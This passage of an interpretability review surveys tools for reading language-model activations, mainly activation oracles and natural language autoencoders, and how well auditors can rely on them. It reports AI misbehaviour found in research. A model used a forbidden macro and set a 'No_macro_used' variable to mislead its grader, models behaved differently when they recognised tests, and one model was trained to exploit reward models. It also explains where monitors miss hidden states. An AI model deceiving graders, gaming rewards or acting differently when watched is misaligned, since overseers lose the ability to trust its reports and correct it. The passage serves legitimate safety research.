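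Some researchers doubt that autoencoders are needed. The main justification for autoencoders is superposition, which seems to make single neurons represent several unrelated concepts. Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that much of the early evidence for this came from design flaws in one image model. In networks without those flaws, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what each neuron adds to a language model's residual stream. In about 1 per cent or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for instance, adds "John" whether the text is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, or about who wrote the Gospel of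 John.

If these results hold widely, auditors could study a model's own parts instead of an approximation of them. They would still have to work out what it means for a neuron to activate more or less strongly. A list of the concepts that neurons add is no better than a list of autoencoder features at showing that a repayment estimate has moved by two points.

### Roles that the auditor has to supply

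DISCOVER, which McCoy and colleagues used to fit tensor products to activations, requires a person to propose the fillers and roles first. It therefore suits auditors who already know a problem's structure, such as which number in a sum comes first, much better than auditors looking for an unknown influence.

An auditor could still use the method for detection by studying what the fitted formula leaves out. After fitting a formula to the model's activations, the auditor would replace the activations with the formula's output and look for inputs on which the model's answer changes. Something the formula omits must matter for those inputs. This replacement barely lowered GPT-OSS-20b's accuracy in McCoy's experiments, so what the formula omitted mattered little on average for those tasks, though it could still matter a great deal for a few inputs.

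Even if no answer changes, the formula may contain the influence the auditor wants to find. The surname is a word in the application, so it would be one of the fillers. Its fitted vector could include whatever lowers the repayment estimate, and the formula would then reproduce the biased decisions perfectly. Success would show that the listed parts are enough to produce the decisions, but not which of them the model should have ignored.

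### Translating activations into text

An activation oracle is a language model fine-tuned to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, tested oracles on a model that had learned to play Taboo, in which it hints at a secret word without saying it. An oracle could reveal both the model's goal and the word, "tree". Oracles did better when trained on more varied tasks, and they also worked in settings very different from their training.

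An oracle must be given a question, and the wording can affect the answer. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained oracles and found that simple rewording raised or lowered their scores by up to 10 per cent. When asked about a response on bypassing electronic locks, one oracle generated an unrelated story about making brand names memorable.

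An oracle can also answer correctly without reading anything hidden, by reconstructing the text around an activation and answering from that. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) calls this a text-inversion confound and suggests training with better conversational data and activations from several layers and positions, among other changes. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) uses one model to turn the activation into text before it sees any question and another to answer from that text alone, so the question can't influence the readout. But if the first model recovers only the original text, the auditor still learns nothing about hidden computation.

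Fraser-Taliente and colleagues removed the question altogether. Their natural language autoencoder consists of two language models. One describes an activation in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description. The researchers train both to improve

fraction of variance explained = 1 − average squared error / variance of the activations

A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the average activation. The two models first learned from summaries that Claude wrote, which gave a score of about 0.3 to 0.4. Joint training then raised the score to between 0.6 and 0.8.

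Descriptions of activations have exposed reasoning that models did not write down. In one training task, Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros. It used one anyway and added a variable called "No_macro_used", set to "True". Descriptions of its activations referred to a grader and to the variable as a way to mislead that grader, but its written output didn't mention a grader or misleading one.

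Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 recognised tests as tests. They read descriptions at 50 random tokens in each transcript and flagged the transcript if any description mentioned a test. They flagged more than 5 per cent of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in its text. They flagged 4 per cent of ordinary coding sessions, which they took as the approximate background rate. The flagged share changed as expected when they steered the model towards or away from thinking of tests, and it usually fell when they made the prompts more realistic. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) accepts that these checks show some state tracks the difference between tests and real use. The checks are weaker evidence that the state is a belief about being tested, because a state that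 responded only to the prompt's style could change in most of the same ways.

Translation did better than sparse autoencoders in a direct comparison. An AI agent investigated a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that researchers had trained to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that score answers during training. With a translator, the agent could find the underlying motive without searching the training data. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. They had features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea that connected these habits. Translators trained on a later layer also missed that idea, so the choice of layer mattered too.

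### False details and missed states

A description can get the subject right and the facts wrong. In an example from *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026), the excerpt was a notice about a Korean-language event whose winner would receive Cornell gift cards. The description correctly mentioned Korean language and culture but named UC Berkeley and Loyola Chicago, which were not in the excerpt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that statements about themes were true more often than statements about names or quotations. They give more weight to a statement if it recurs in the descriptions of several nearby tokens, because true statements recur more often than false ones.

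These checks compare descriptions with the text the model was reading. No such text exists for checking statements about the model's motives, so nobody knows whether those statements are wrong as often.

Bazzani and Mossing added a reward for true statements in the last 50 rounds of training, which made descriptions considerably more accurate with little effect on most other abilities. When they used a similar reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague. The description of the Korean event, for example, became "likely university setting", which avoids the error by leaving out the detail.

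Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee true descriptions either. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, researchers started translators for Qwen2.5-7B on entirely implausible statements. After training, these translators rebuilt activations almost as well as normal translators did, although 99.3 per cent of their statements were implausible. The model that writes the descriptions and the model that rebuilds activations from them can learn a shared code in which words don't have their usual meanings. This resembles the problem Sutter and colleagues found with flexible mappings, where a good fit showed little about the network. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of such a code in their own translators, since paraphrasing a description or translating it into French barely affected reconstruction.

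A translator can also miss something at most of the token positions an auditor might read. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes tests on twelve models fine-tuned to hint at a secret word. The translators had been trained on the original models, as an auditor's often would be, because training a new one for each fine-tuned model is expensive. The word appeared in their output at 14 to 27 per cent of positions. If positions were independent, an auditor who read ten of them would have a 78 per cent chance of seeing the word at least once at the 14 per cent rate. Neighbouring positions probably fail together, so the real chance is likely lower.

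Reading every position is often impractical, because a translator writes about 500 tokens for each activation. Bazzani and Mossing tried averaging activations over a window and describing the average. Averaging helped when a model had invented a fact, since the evidence was present throughout the invented passage, but it made the secret word harder to find, because the word was mostly readable at one position. In an average over 64 positions, a state present at only one keeps 1/64 of its weight.

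### Quantities and bindings in words

A translator can convey some exact quantities. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a code-execution tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The translator's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before using the tool, and a separate analysis found features for numbers ending in 91. But the model was about to write 491, so the number already had a form in words, whereas Haiku's count of the characters on a line never needs one.

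The training objective does little to make a translator report such a count. It rewards a description for how much of the activation it explains, whereas an auditor cares about what affects the output. If the count accounts for 1 per cent of the variance in an activation, omitting it lowers the reconstruction score by only about 0.01. A difference between 42 and 44 characters accounts for much less, although it could decide where the line breaks.

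Bazzani and Mossing found signs of this conflict between goals. During the first 100 rounds of training, descriptions got better at naming plausible methods for mathematics problems and at dating old books. They then got worse at both while reconstruction kept improving. Scores for guessing a blogger's age group, their closest test to reading a quantity, did not improve after the first 100 rounds. Even the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 had more trouble inferring age from the text than inferring the other attributes, so the activations may contain little information about age.

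None of Bazzani and Mossing's tests measures whether a description gets a binding right, such as who owes money to whom. Descriptions get themes right most often, but "Ann owes Joe money" and "Joe owes Ann money" have the same theme. An auditor could have the reconstructing model rebuild the activation from each version and see which comes closer to the original. On average, removing true statements did damage reconstruction more than removing false ones, but the difference was too noisy to settle individual cases.

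The bank most needs to know whether a different surname would have changed the decision. Bazzani and Mossing tested something similar by giving Qwen3-8B 30 questions with the right answer marked, followed by one with a wrong answer marked. When the model got the last question wrong, a judge had to decide from a description whether the mark had caused the error. Neither longer training nor an improved method raised the judge's score after the first 100 rounds. They also cite a 2026 study in which several tools that read activations, including translators, were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether a change to the prompt would alter a model's behaviour. An auditor who suspects the surname would do better to change it and run the model again, using the translator mainly for ideas about what to change.

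In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced in December that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted from trying to explain neural networks completely to practical work that could improve safety within about 18 months. Explaining a model's mechanisms completely had proved difficult, while translating internal states into text was proving tractable and already formed the basis of monitors in production. The team did not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Its reasons for the shift included models' growing ability to solve problems without writing out their reasoning and the need to investigate real incidents of misbehaviour.

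### Whether format matters if a tool works

One could object that auditors don't need to know whether a tool reads symbols, magnitudes or something else, as long as it predicts misbehaviour. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) sets out an approach that supports this view. It describes how Google DeepMind's team gave up trying to reverse-engineer whole models and now judges methods by their results on measurable tasks related to safety. It also advocates "method minimalism", which means trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting and probing, and developing new ones only when those fail.

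Their best example is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had unexpectedly dropped to zero, because it had become much better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a vector for awareness of being tested from its activations, misaligned behaviour appeared about 8 per cent of the time. This change was enough to show that the tests had been misleading, and the researchers didn't need to know whether the awareness was a symbol or a magnitude.

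The objection succeeds for positive findings that auditors can check in this way, but it is much weaker when a tool finds nothing. If subtracting the vector had made no difference, Sonnet 4.5 might have been well behaved, or its awareness might have taken a form that one vector couldn't remove. Even the 8 per cent figure could be too low, because the vector only partly solved the problem. Nanda makes a similar point about interpretability in general, in a passage quoted in *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026). Nanda is optimistic about using interpretability to demonstrate misalignment, "but failure to do so tells us little".

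How much a failure tells us depends on how often the tool would have detected the problem. If d is the chance of an alarm when there is hidden computation of a certain kind, and f is the chance of a false alarm, then

odds after no alarm = odds before × (1 − d) / (1 − f)

Suppose the auditor begins with a 10 per cent suspicion that surnames affect the bank's decisions, and f is 1 per cent. If the tool detects such effects 90 per cent of the time, the lack of an alarm reduces the suspicion to 1.1 per cent. If it detects them 5 per cent of the time, the suspicion falls only to 9.6 per cent. The same tool could detect a surname flag 90 per cent of the time and a two-point shift in an estimate 5 per cent of the time.

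Pragmatists can use measurable tasks to estimate a tool's detection rate, but the tasks have to include the kinds of state that the auditor is worried about. Secret words and named concepts are easy to plant and score, and they suit tools that return words, but good results on them are little evidence that a tool can detect graded quantities. In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, Yogesh adds that a translator can invent the thoughts that an auditor is trying to monitor. The tasks should therefore also include models with nothing to find.

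Bazzani and Mossing add the vector for a concept to a model's activations at several strengths and check whether the description mentions the concept. This shows roughly how strong a state has to be for the translator to detect it. An auditor could adapt the test to a quantity, for example by moving the bank model's repayment estimate from 64 to 62 per cent along whatever curve it normally follows. If the model then rejects more applicants but the tool reports no difference, finding nothing in the original model doesn't rule out a shift of that size.
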